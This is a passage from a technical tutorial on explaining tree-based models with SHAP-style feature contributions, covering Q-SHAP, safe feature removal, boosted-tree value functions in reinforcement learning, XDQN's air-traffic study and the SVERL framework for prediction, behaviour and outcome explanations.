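| | Simulated, regression | Simulated, classification | Genome, regression | Genome, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, training data | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
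| Mean absolute SHAP value, validation data | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Permutation importance, validation data | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| TreeInner with PreDecomp | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TreeInner with Shapley values | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the simulated regression task, gain usually ranked noise above the relevant features. TreeInner did much better, but its score of 0.64 is still far from reliable. The simulation was built to be hard, with a very weak signal and few values for each relevant feature. On the genome data, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

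The mean absolute SHAP value scored 0.38 on both validation and training data. The model's predictions change with the noise features on any data, and the measure accurately reflects those changes. It is therefore a reasonable way to describe what the model does, but unsuitable for finding which features are truly predictive.

Loecher found a similar pattern in random forests. On a comparable classification task, gain had an AUC of 0.10, the mean absolute SHAP value 0.66, and the best correction based on left-out examples 0.92. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes corrections for SHAP values. One shrinks each feature's training-data contributions according to how well they agree with those on new data. Another penalises features whose apparent importance is unstable. This penalty lowered the scores of uninformative features with many values, although the paper does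 not present it as a complete solution.

### Divide R² among the features

Mean absolute SHAP values have the unit of the prediction, and their total has no simple meaning. Shares of R² add up to the model's R². In *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees*, a method called Q-SHAP makes them practical to compute for boosted trees: Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees*, start from the squared error when only the features in S are known,

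Q(S) = Σ_i [ y_i − f_(x_i)(S) ]²,

where f_(x_i)(S) is the path-dependent expected output. The model's R² is 1 − Q(N)/Q(∅), with N the set of all features. A feature's share is its Shapley value for the reduction in Q, divided by Q(∅).

Suppose that adding a feature changes the expected output from a to b. The squared error then falls by

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = 2y·(b − a) − (b² − a²).

When averaged over orders, the first part can be computed using only ordinary Shapley values, but the second also requires the Shapley values of the squared output. A tree's expected output is a sum over leaves, so its square is a sum over pairs of leaves. Q-SHAP goes through these pairs, which takes O(L²D²) time per tree and input, regardless of the number of features in the dataset.

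Squaring the output of a whole boosted model would also involve every pair of trees. Q-SHAP avoids this by dividing each tree's reduction in error among the features, using the residuals left by the earlier trees as that tree's targets. In the robot example, the battery tree lowered the total squared error from 104 to 56, and the reach tree then lowered it to 29. Each tree uses only one feature, so the battery's share is 48/104 = 0.46 and the reach feature's is 27/104 = 0.26. These add up to the model's R² of 0.72.

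This shortcut keeps the earlier trees' predictions at their full values instead of hiding a feature from all trees at once. If two features are correlated, the one that appears in later trees gets credit only for the remaining error, so the contributions again depend somewhat on order.

Jiang and colleagues compared Q-SHAP with two sampling methods, SAGE and SPVIM, on simulated data with known answers. In a typical setting with 1,000 examples and 100 features, the sum of the features' shares was 0.02 to 0.03 too high for Q-SHAP, 0.05 to 0.06 too low for SAGE and about 0.25 too high for SPVIM. Q-SHAP was generally hundreds of times faster than both. It assigned almost nothing to irrelevant features, but these were all yes/no features, which have only one possible threshold, so the test could not reveal a bias towards features with many values.

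The method is now available as a package for R and Python that supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a model of house prices in 20,640 Californian districts. The model's R² is 0.765, of which median income accounts for 0.466, proximity to the ocean for 0.115, longitude for 0.067 and latitude for 0.059. The other five features share the remaining 0.057. The example uses the training data, so these figures describe how well the model fits, not how well it would predict prices in new districts.

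The package has a faster algorithm for CatBoost's symmetric trees. Two inputs that reach the same leaf of such a tree have the same contributions, so the program needs at most one calculation per leaf. With 100 trees of depth 6, explaining 100,000 inputs took about 0.14 seconds.

### Before dropping a feature

People often remove a feature because its mean absolute SHAP value is low. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can be a mistake even if the value is exactly zero. They construct a function of two features whose inputs all lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's interventional contribution is zero everywhere on the ring. This happens because the calculation also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and the outputs there cancel the effect.

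Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, then compute the average size of each feature's contributions on the shuffled data. They prove that if this average is small, removing the feature has little effect on the output. Shuffling columns separately is the opposite of the earlier advice to keep reference rows whole. It creates many unrealistic inputs, so the averages are better for deciding which features to drop than for explaining typical predictions.

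A low score can also result from an arbitrary choice during training. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the importance of a group of correlated features tends to concentrate on a few of them, typically those that the model split on early. Two models with nearly the same error but different training settings can therefore rank the features very differently. Scoring the group as a whole, by summing its contributions for each input and then averaging the absolute values of the sums, reduces the problem.

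### What plots add to a bar chart

A summary plot shows both how common an effect is and how large it is, whereas a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values combines the two. The plot has one row per feature, and each row has one dot per input. A dot's horizontal position shows the contribution, its colour shows the feature's value, and dots pile up where many inputs have similar contributions.

Lundberg and colleagues drew both charts for their mortality model, which covers 14,407 people and 79 features. Many medical measurements look unimportant in the bar chart but have long tails to the right in the summary plot, because they greatly increase the predicted risk for a few people. The summary plot's colours also show the direction of an effect, such as the higher risk for men, which the bars cannot show.

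These rare, large effects always raised the risk. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long. The baseline probably explains part of this asymmetry. Most people have normal test results, so the average prediction is close to the prediction for a normal result, and a normal result can lower the predicted risk only slightly.

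A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. For systolic blood pressure, the plot shows where the predicted risk starts to rise. People with the same reading of 180 can have quite different contributions because of the interaction with age described earlier. A partial dependence plot, the older alternative, hides this variation because it shows only the average output for each blood pressure.

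Vertical spread in a dependence plot usually indicates an interaction. If a model only adds separate feature effects, its interventional contributions show no spread. Path-dependent contributions can spread even for such a model when features are correlated, because the averages then depend on which branch the input takes.

SHAP interaction values, which separate pairwise interactions from main effects, show where the spread comes from. Lundberg and colleagues split the blood pressure plot in two, one without the interaction with age and one with only that interaction. They did the same for age and sex. Being male always raised the predicted risk, but the difference between men and women was largest at about age 60, which the summary plot could not show. They suggest that heart disease in men around that age may be the reason, though the plot shows only what the model learned.

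Lundberg and colleagues group inputs by their contributions, as in their 2018 test, and call this supervised clustering. Contributions all share one unit, so the method avoids comparing years of age with units of blood pressure, as ordinary clustering must. In the mortality data, supervised clustering grouped people who had similar predicted risks for similar reasons.

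## Obtain a boosted-tree value function and explain its estimates

All the methods so far start from a trained tree model, but most reinforcement learning systems estimate values with neural networks. One solution is to train boosted trees as the value function, so that the contributions explain the estimates the agent uses. The alternative is to train the trees to mimic a neural network. The contributions then explain the mimic model, and they apply to the network only if the two models are close enough.

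### Fitted Q iteration

Fitted Q iteration turns value learning into a series of ordinary regression problems. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) combines it with several kinds of tree ensembles. The algorithm needs only a fixed set of recorded transitions, which can come from any policy. Each transition consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.

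1. Set Q₀(s, a) to zero for every state and action.
2. For each transition, compute the target y = r + γ·max_a′ Q_(k−1)(s′, a′). If the episode ended there, the target is just r.
3. Train a new regression model, Q_k, to predict y from s and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k reaches a chosen limit. The agent then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

Q₁ estimates the immediate reward, Q₂ the best return over two steps, and so on. A single target is noisy if rewards and next states are random, but regression with squared error estimates the average target, which is what the Bellman equation requires.

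Take the three-cell corridor from the first section, and suppose that the data includes every move and the model fits the targets exactly. The values then develop as follows:

| Move | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Q₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last cell, forward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle cell, forward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First cell, forward | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Middle cell, back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

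Each round adds one more step of future reward to the values, so the number of rounds limits how far into the future they extend. Ernst and colleagues give a bound for choosing this number. If no reward is larger than B in size and each Q_k is exact, an agent that follows Q_N loses at most 2·γ^N·B/(1 − γ)² of return compared with the best policy. With B = 1, this bound falls below 0.1 after 73 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after 1,215 rounds at γ = 0.99.

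Waiting until Q_k stops changing is less reliable, because Q_k may never settle. Ernst and colleagues prove convergence for models that predict a weighted average of the training targets, as long as the weights stay the same in every round. Trees with completely random splits can meet this condition, but boosted trees don't, because their splits depend on the targets, which change from round to round. The guarantee is not essential in practice, since partly randomised trees without it performed better in the experiments than completely random ones. However, the experiments did not include boosting.

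Boosting adds a second loop inside the first. *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains* (Das, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) presents the two loops as separate procedures. The outer loop computes new Bellman targets, and the inner loop trains a complete boosted model on them, fitting each tree to the residuals left by the earlier trees. Each round starts a new model, so an explanation of the final values involves only the last round's trees. Das and colleagues designed their version for problems in which the number of objects varies, such as stacking blocks. It also collects new episodes in each round and mixes a little of the old estimate into each target.

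### Values learned from hospital records

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applied fitted Q iteration with XGBoost to the records of 78 children on ECMO, a form of life support for heart or lung failure. Each hour, clinicians could raise, lower or keep each of four settings, such as the blood flow through the machine. The reward combined changes in vital signs and blood tests with penalties for neurological injury. The researchers trained twelve models, one for each choice on each setting, using only the hours in which clinicians had made that choice.

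They used a γ of 0.99 but ran only ten rounds after an initial fit to the rewards, so the values cover eleven hours, although the average record lasted 80. A feature's contribution to one of these values would explain a forecast of the next eleven hours, not the child's prospects over the whole treatment.

Training a separate model for each action also means that the path-dependent baselines for "raise" and "keep" average over different patients, because the covers in the "raise" model count only the hours in which clinicians raised the setting. Interventional contributions avoid this if the program uses the same reference rows for every action.

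More seriously, plain fitted Q iteration tends to overrate actions that are rare in the data. This is a form of maximization bias, and the agent cannot correct it by trying the action. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues therefore clustered similar states and counted how often clinicians had taken each action in each cluster. If the count was below a threshold of 5, 10 or 15, the algorithm kept the clinicians' probability of choosing that action and could shift probability only among the other actions.

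Suppose that in some state the model's estimates are 4 for "keep", 5 for "raise" and 9 for "lower", but clinicians chose "lower" only 2% of the time and too few times to meet the threshold. Plain fitted Q iteration uses 9 as the value of this state. The constrained version uses 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.08.

The constrained policy disagreed with clinicians 71% less than the plain one did, and its estimated value was higher than that of a policy trained only to imitate clinicians. This estimate came from another model fitted to recorded data, so it doesn't establish that patients would do better. The counts are also useful for interpreting explanations. In the example, the contributions to the value of "lower" would add up to 9 minus the baseline and look as precise as any others, though only a handful of cases support them.

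Medical records can also mislead when they omit something that influenced treatment. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (Brown and Petrik, 2018) describes a well-known case in which decision trees recommended sending home pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients rarely had complications in the data because the hospital always sent them to intensive care. Feature contributions would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the trees' predicted risk.

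*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) addresses the case where doctors responded to factors nobody recorded. Its version of fitted Q iteration computes bounds on the values, given a limit on how strongly those factors influenced treatment. If the bounds are far from the ordinary value, the estimate depends so heavily on assumptions about unrecorded factors that a detailed breakdown of it means little.

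### Adding trees while the agent learns

Abel, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Exploratory Gradient Boosting for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Domains*, merged the two loops and let the agent collect new data between trees. After each episode, their program fits one small tree to the residuals

r + γ·max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

multiplies its output by a learning rate and adds it to Q. The agent uses the updated Q in the next episode. Older trees stay in the model, although the program computed their targets with an earlier Q.

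In 500 episodes of blackjack, this method learned to play much better than boosted trees or random forests retrained every 50 episodes. But the retrained models used only 50 episodes of data at a time, whereas fitted Q iteration can use all the data the agent has collected, so the comparison doesn't show that adding one tree at a time is better in general.

Abel and colleagues also tested the method in Minecraft, where the agent had to cross a small grid. The best possible total reward was about −31. After 100 episodes, the method reached −34 when the agent explored by favouring actions it had rarely tried in similar states, and −83 when it explored at random. The best retrained model reached about −120. These are averages over only five trials. The inputs were mostly distances between visual features of the game's images, so contributions would have been hard to interpret even with an accurate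 value function.

Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning (GBRL), the framework by Fuhrer and colleagues, extends this approach to larger problems. It is an actor-critic method, which means that it learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. Each update has three steps:

1. The agent acts with the current model, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
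2. For each state, the program computes how the model's outputs should change. The policy outputs should make actions with a positive advantage more likely, and the value output should move towards the return.
3. The program fits one new tree to these changes, scales its output and adds it to the model.

Every leaf holds both policy outputs and a value, so the actor and the critic share the same splits. Sharing halves the memory and doubles the training speed without lowering the scores. Since the policy and value gradients can differ greatly in size, the larger one could dominate the choice of splits. GBRL prevents this by normalising the gradients or by comparing only their directions. To explain the value, a program uses the value in each leaf and ignores the policy outputs, though some splits may exist mainly because they improved the policy.

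Standard libraries are designed for a fixed dataset, so they are slow when the training data keeps changing. Building 1,000 trees, each on a new batch of 128 examples, took 5.5 seconds with GBRL, 36 with CatBoost and 67 with XGBoost.

### Where trees do better than neural networks

Fuhrer and colleagues compared GBRL with neural networks, using the same learning algorithm for both and five random seeds:

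| Tasks | Input | Result for GBRL |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small grid worlds with objects | Categories such as "red ball" | Clearly better |
| Simulated football | Positions of players and ball | Better in most scenarios, equal in the rest |
| Classic control, such as balancing a pole | A few physical quantities | About equal |
| Atari games | The 128 bytes of the console's memory | Worse in most games |

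Trees did well when each feature had a clear meaning, which is also when contributions are easiest to interpret. A single byte of game memory may mean little without the others, and a tree can test only one feature at each split. Part of GBRL's advantage in MiniGrid may come from the encoding, since GBRL received 51 categorical features while the network received a long list of zeros and ones. The network also had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

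### The growing number of trees

A neural network stays the same size throughout training, but GBRL adds a tree with every update. Suppose the agent collects 2,048 steps at a time and trains on them ten times in batches of 128. That adds 160 trees per collection, or about 78,000 in a million steps. Explaining one state with TreeSHAP would then take about 78 times as long as with a 1,000-tree model of the same depth. Fuhrer and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is unbounded and suggest pruning or compressing the model.

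Path-dependent contributions also depend on the age of the trees. Each tree's covers describe the states in the batch that trained it, and early batches come from an agent that had learned little. If the warehouse robot often ran out of power in its first episodes but now rarely does, the early trees still average over many states with an empty battery. Interventional contributions with recent states as reference data don't have this problem.

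Brown and Petrik tried to limit the size of a similar model, which learned a policy by adding trees. Once the model reached its size limit, their program removed old trees and trained new ones partly on the old trees' predictions. Performance in the pole-balancing task began to fall when the program started replacing trees, and it never really recovered. Even when no trees were replaced, the model needed 8,000 to 10,000 episodes to approach the maximum score, which a neural network reached after about 400.

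*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with if-then rules. Its model estimates each action's value as a weighted sum of a fixed number of rules. Each update removes the rule with the smallest weight, searches for a better one and recalculates all the weights. On seven classic tasks, the model matched or exceeded standard neural network methods. A person can read each rule's effect on the value directly. But a rule such as "if the battery is low and the charger is far away, subtract 5" involves two features, and dividing the 5 points between them still requires something like Shapley values.

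### A SHAP analysis that explains a policy, not a value

Fuhrer and colleagues used SHAP values in a MiniGrid task with a misleading clue. A room contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and the agent must pick up the one named in a mission text. The room may also contain a red box, beside either the target ball or another ball. An agent that learns to look for the box instead of reading the mission will fail when the box is beside another ball. GBRL scored higher than the neural network in all the arrangements.

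The SHAP analysis covered the last action of a successful run in which the box stood next to the target, a red ball. In GBRL, the target had the largest positive contribution, followed by the mission, and the other balls had the most negative contributions. In the network, the mission had a negative contribution, and the cells around the target mattered most. This fits the network's lower scores, but it comes from only one decision. The scores with the box in different places are stronger evidence that the network relied on the wrong clue.

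The output in this analysis was the logit for picking up the target. A logit is a score from which the policy calculates the probability of an action:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b),

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions. The analysis therefore explains a policy output, not a value. A contribution of +2 to a logit doesn't mean 2 more points of return. It may not even make the action more likely, because adding 2 to every action's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To explain the value with the same trees, a program would have to run the calculation on the values in the leaves.

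### Copying a trained network

If a neural network already performs well, it may be easier to copy it than to replace it. The usual procedure is to collect states, record the network's output for each one, and train boosted trees to predict these outputs. The choice of states matters because the copy will be most accurate where it has the most examples.

*XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023) describes two established ways to collect training data for a boosted-tree copy of a Q-network. Experience training uses the state-action pairs the agent met while the network was learning and labels them with the network's Q-values. It needs no new simulation, but many of the pairs come from early, poor versions of the policy. In active play, the copy chooses the actions and the finished network supplies the Q-value for each one. The data then covers the states the copy itself reaches, but collecting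 it requires additional runs after the network is trained.

Brown and Petrik give an early example of using boosted trees to copy trained agents. They recorded the agents' states and actions in two simple tasks and trained the trees to predict the action from the state. In the pole-balancing task, the trees kept the pole balanced for the full 200 steps in every episode, which the original network did not. In the task of driving a car out of a valley, the trees matched the original agent.

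These trees copied the network's actions rather than its values, so they don't record how much better one action is than another. If the network gives two actions values of 10 and 9.9 in one state and 10 and 0 in another, the recorded action is the same in both. Feature contributions in such a tree therefore show what makes an action more likely, not what raises the expected return.

Brown and Petrik warn that what people learn from the trees may not apply to the original agent. In their pole-balancing task, for example, the trees did better than the network, so they must have acted differently in at least some states. The improvement is welcome if the trees are to replace the network, but the difference in behavior is a problem if they are supposed to explain it.

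### How XDQN works

XDQN trains the boosted-tree copy and the neural network together. It modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a method in which a neural network learns Q-values. An ordinary DQN calculates the targets for this network with a second one, the target network. The target network is an earlier version of the first, and the program updates it only occasionally so that the targets don't shift at every step. XDQN replaces the target network with gradient-boosted regression trees.

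With Q_net for the network and Q_tree for the trees, the algorithm is:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_net, or sometimes a random action, and stores the transition in a memory.
2. The program draws transitions from the memory and computes the target r + γ·max_a′ Q_tree(s′, a′) for each. If the episode ended there, the target is r.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q_net(s, a) and the target.
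4. Every nine episodes, it discards the trees and trains new ones on recent state-action pairs. Their targets are the current values of Q_net(s, a).
5. After training, the trees can replace the network and choose the actions.

A setting called K determines how far back "recent" goes. A larger K gives the trees more examples but includes states from older, worse policies, which makes the data less like active play and more like experience training. The current network computes the target for every pair, regardless of the pair's age.

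Unlike an ordinary target network, which copies the network exactly, the trees approximate it, so their errors affect what the network learns. If the trees overestimate the value of the best next action by 1 point, the network's target is too high by γ. The network may then learn this error, and the next set of trees will copy it. Kontogiannis and Vouros warn that large errors can make the method fail completely. This happened when they tried single trees with linear models in the leaves, which are easier to read than boosted trees.

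The boosted trees are up to 45 levels deep. The root of each tree has one branch per action, so each action has its own subtree. The program explains the predictions with Feature Contributions, Delgado-Panadero and colleagues' version of the path method. Kontogiannis and Vouros chose it over SHAP partly because of the outlier test described earlier, which is weak evidence. In trees this deep, its contributions may differ noticeably from Shapley values.

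### Results in air-traffic management

Kontogiannis and Vouros tested XDQN on a planning problem in Spanish airspace. The airspace is divided into sectors, each with a limit on how many flights may cross it in a given period. A sector that exceeds its limit is a hotspot. Each flight is an agent that chooses a ground delay of 0 to 10 minutes at every ten-minute step. The reward reflects the time spent in hotspots and the accumulated delay. All agents share the same model.

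Each flight's state has 81 variables, including the flight's delay so far, the number of hotspots on its route, the sectors it crosses, the minutes it spends in each sector and its take-off time. These quantities are meaningful to air-traffic staff, so feature contributions suit this task well.

The researchers used three busy days in July 2019, each with more than 6,500 flights, and averaged five runs per day. A flight counts as delayed if it waits more than four minutes.

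| | Hotspots at the start | Hotspots left, DQN | Hotspots left, XDQN | Average delay in minutes, DQN | Average delay in minutes, XDQN | Delayed flights, DQN | Delayed flights, XDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 13.04 | 13.19 | 1,557 | 1,619 |
| 8 July | 79 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 11.40 | 11.73 | 1,387 | 1,332 |
| 14 July | 92 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.72 | 13.46 | 1,645 | 1,849 |

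Kontogiannis and Vouros describe the performance as similar. This is fair for the first two days, but on 14 July XDQN's average delay was 26% longer and it delayed 12% more flights. Training began from a network pretrained on several days of traffic. The listed days include 5 and 8 July but not 14 July, so XDQN may do worse on unfamiliar traffic.

Performance in the table means how well the network manages traffic after learning from the trees' targets. The results therefore don't directly show how well the trees would manage traffic on their own.

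### Why average fidelity is not enough

Kontogiannis and Vouros measured fidelity in two ways. The first was the mean absolute error between Q_tree and Q_net for each action, which ranged from 0.24 to 2.12 depending on the action and the day, while the Q-values themselves were around 200 in size. The second was the share of states in which the trees and the network rank the same action best, which was 88.5% on 5 July, 81.9% on 8 July and 90.9% on 14 July.

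An error of 1 in 200 sounds negligible, but the agent's choice depends on the differences between actions, which can be much smaller than the values:

| | No delay | Two minutes' delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 200.5 | 200.0 | No delay |
| Trees | 200.5 | 201.0 | Two minutes' delay |

The trees match the network's value for one action and overestimate the other by only 0.5%, but this reverses the choice. If the trees' error is at most e for every action, the two models are guaranteed to choose the same action only when the network's best action leads the next best by more than 2e, which is 2 points when e = 1.

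A large error can also be harmless. If the trees overrate every action by 5 points, the mean absolute error is 5 but no choice changes. A report on a copied value function should therefore include both how closely the copy matches the original's values and how often it leads to the same choices.

Easy cases can inflate the percentage of matching choices. On 14 July, about 70% of flights were not in any hotspot at the start. If the network delayed none of them, a copy that always chose "no delay" would match it on at least those flights without having learned anything about hotspots. Reporting agreement separately for flights in hotspots, or for states in which the network's top two actions are close, would be more informative.

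High fidelity didn't coincide with good performance either. The trees matched the network most closely on 14 July, the day XDQN fell furthest behind DQN. This is possible because fidelity is measured against the network that learned from the trees, not against an ordinary DQN.

### The contributions in the air-traffic task

For a local explanation, Kontogiannis and Vouros took a state in which the trees' estimates favoured a two-minute delay. They computed each feature's contribution to the estimated values of that delay and of no delay, and displayed the features whose two contributions differed by more than 0.5. The features that most favoured the delay were the sectors of the flight's first and last hotspots and the minutes the flight would spend in the last sector on its route.

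The global explanation averaged such differences over many states in which the trees had chosen a delay. On average, the flight's existing delay, the number of its hotspots and the sector of its second hotspot favoured no delay, while the take-off time and the minutes spent in the first and fifth sectors favoured a delay.

The result for the number of hotspots is surprising because delays are meant to resolve hotspots. It could come from flights with few hotspots, flights with many, or both. A signed average can't distinguish these cases, but a dependence plot of the difference in contribution against the number of hotspots would.

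XDQN can also show how the explanation changes during training. It trains new trees every nine episodes, so 1,600 episodes produce about 177 versions of the copy. Kontogiannis and Vouros plotted the average size of the contributions at five points between episodes 360 and 1,600, for no delay and for a two-minute delay. Most features, including the existing delay, the number of hotspots and the take-off time, steadily gained or lost importance.

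This is an advantage over copying only the finished network, but the plots have two limitations. They include only the eight features with the largest contributions at the end of training, so a feature that mattered early and then faded would be missing. Contributions can also grow because the Q-values grow during training, even when the relative importance of the features stays the same. Dividing each feature's average contribution by the total for all features would separate the two effects.

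### When the contributions apply to the network

If the trees choose the actions, their contributions explain the agent's own estimates. If the network still chooses them, the trees must match its outputs for their contributions to explain its estimates, but matching is not enough. In the earlier example of the battery and its charge light, suppose the network assigns 10 points to a charged battery and 0 otherwise, while the tree copy uses the light instead. The two models agree in every state that occurs. Yet for a charged battery, the network's interventional contributions are 5 for the battery and 0 for the light, and the copy's are the reverse.

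The models differ on mixed inputs, such as a charged battery with the light off, where the network outputs 10 and the copy outputs 0. For interventional contributions, the copy must therefore match the network on these inputs too, which a program can test by running both models on them. For conditional contributions, which are 2.5 each in both models, the copy only needs to match the network in realistic states.

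The size of the copy's error limits how far its interventional contributions can be from the network's. The network's output is the copy's output plus the error, so each feature's Shapley value for the network is its Shapley value for the copy plus its Shapley value for the error. If the error is at most e in absolute value on every real or mixed input, adding one feature can change the error by at most 2e. Each of the network's contributions is therefore within 2e of the copy's, provided that both calculations use the same reference rows. With e = 1, a contribution of 5 in the copy means between 3 and 7 in the network, while a contribution of 0.5 in the copy could have either sign in the network.

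The contributions in the air-traffic study don't meet this standard because they come from the path method, which relies on splits and node values. A network has neither, so it has no corresponding quantity to compare them with. The display threshold of 0.5 is also small compared with the copy's errors. The mean absolute error was below 0.5 on all three days only for "no delay", and individual errors can be much larger than the mean. The smaller displayed differences may therefore reflect the copy's errors, although they are still valid explanations of the trees.

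*Explainable deep reinforcement learning via online mimicking* (Makris, 2025) extended joint training to continuous actions, such as how hard to push. An XGBoost model copied a neural network's policy, and the training procedure then adjusted the network to bring it closer to the trees. In four simulated tasks, the two ended up so similar that either could replace the other. But the network's policy differed considerably from the one it would have learned alone, and the difference grew with the complexity of the task, so the trees could explain the adjusted network but not one trained in the ordinary way.

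## Interpret a contribution to a value estimate

If the contributions are exact and come from the model the agent uses, a contribution of +5 from "item within reach" means that the feature raises the estimated return by 5 points relative to the baseline. This doesn't imply that the agent acts on the feature, or that the agent would collect 5 points fewer without the feature.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier work had often mixed up these claims. They call their own framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give its fullest version, which separates three targets:

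- Prediction: why does the agent, or an observer, expect this return?
- Behaviour: why does the agent act as it does in this state?
- Outcome: what does the return that the agent really collects depend on?

### A formula for each target

All three use the ordinary Shapley formula and differ only in the function that describes what happens when some features are unknown. For a state s and a set S of known features, let p(s′ | s_S) be the share of visits to state s′ among all the agent's visits to states that match s on every feature in S.

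For a prediction, the function is the average value estimate over those visits:

V_s(S) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_S) · V(s′).

The same formula with Q(s′, a) in place of V(s′) explains an action value. For behaviour, the function is the average probability of taking action a:

π_s,a(S) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_S) · π(a | s′).

For an outcome, it is the expected return from s under a modified policy μ:

G_s(S) = E_μ[ G_t | s_t = s ].

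Whenever the agent is in s, μ chooses actions with the probabilities π_s,a(S), as if the agent could see only the features in S. In every other state, μ matches the agent's normal policy. Any change in return therefore comes from acting on partial information in s.

These are conditional averages. SVERL also works with interventional ones, but Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averages because they avoid evaluating a policy in impossible states.

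Running SHAP on a value function, whether a neural network or boosted trees, explains the function's prediction and requires only the model and some reference states. Explaining the agent's behaviour requires the policy's action probabilities. Explaining an outcome is the most demanding because it requires the returns of policies the agent never followed, which have to come from a simulator or further estimation.

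### Credit without any effect on performance

The 2023 paper contains a gridworld with two columns and three rows, where the top row is the goal. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 10. Going north is always the best action, with a Q-value of 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row. The agent is equally likely to be in any of the four squares below the goal, so the baseline is 8.5.

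For the bottom-left square, the average Q-values for going north are:

| Known features | Average Q-value |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Column | 8.5 |
| Row | 8 |
| Both | 8 |

The row contributes −0.5 to the value estimate and the column contributes 0. But an agent that could not see its row would still go north and collect 8 points, so both features contribute zero to its behaviour and outcome.

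The −0.5 correctly explains the prediction, because the bottom row is farther from the goal than the average square. It is misleading only if someone concludes from it that the agent needs to know its row.

Conversely, a feature that contributes nothing to a value estimate can still matter to how well the agent plays. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is zero in every state and every square contributes zero to the prediction. Beechey and colleagues examine a position in which the agent has to block a winning line. The opponent's two marks contribute most to the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. Someone who used value contributions to decide which inputs to remove would discard these two marks, and the agent might then lose.

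### One road sign, three explanations

The 2025 paper compares all three targets in an example where a car follows road signs at two junctions. Each sign shows an arrow and the distance to the destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

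At the first junction, turning left would lead to an equally long route. At the second, turning right would take the car off the map and end the episode with a return of −1. The contributions are:

| | Arrow, first junction | Distance, first junction | Arrow, second junction | Distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Behaviour (probability of the chosen turn) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
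| Outcome (actual return) | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign lowers the estimate, makes a right turn more likely and has no effect on the return. At the second junction, a car that saw neither the arrow nor the distance would turn each way half the time and collect (9 − 1)/2 = 4 points on average. Either piece of information is enough to identify the junction and collect 9 points, so each contributes half of the 5-point difference.

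The equal shares depend on what the car does when the arrow is hidden. The conditional average assumes the car can work out the right turn from the distance alone. If the car reads only the arrow and turns at random when it is hidden, the outcome contributions at the second junction become 5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance. An outcome explanation should therefore state how the agent would act on partial information.

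A feature can lower the estimate while it helps the agent. Beechey and colleagues show this in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue contributes positively to the outcome because the agent can use it to avoid wasted guesses, but it contributes negatively to the prediction because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

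Information can also hurt performance. In a taxi task from the 2023 paper, knowing the passenger's destination before pickup contributes negatively to the outcome. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

Explaining a second target, such as the agent's behaviour, can test a guess about what a contribution to the first target means. In Minesweeper, two unopened squares that hid mines contributed negatively to the outcome. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. As expected, the two squares' contributions to behaviour were positive for opening them.

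### Explain a choice between two actions

A value function usually gives the agent a separate estimate for each action. A large contribution to the best action's estimate need not explain why that action is best, because the feature may contribute just as much to the others. Suppose a warehouse robot can brake or keep going:

| | Keep going | Brake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 30 | 0 |
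| Position | +18 | +18 | 0 |
| Speed | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Estimate | 50 | 52 | +2 |

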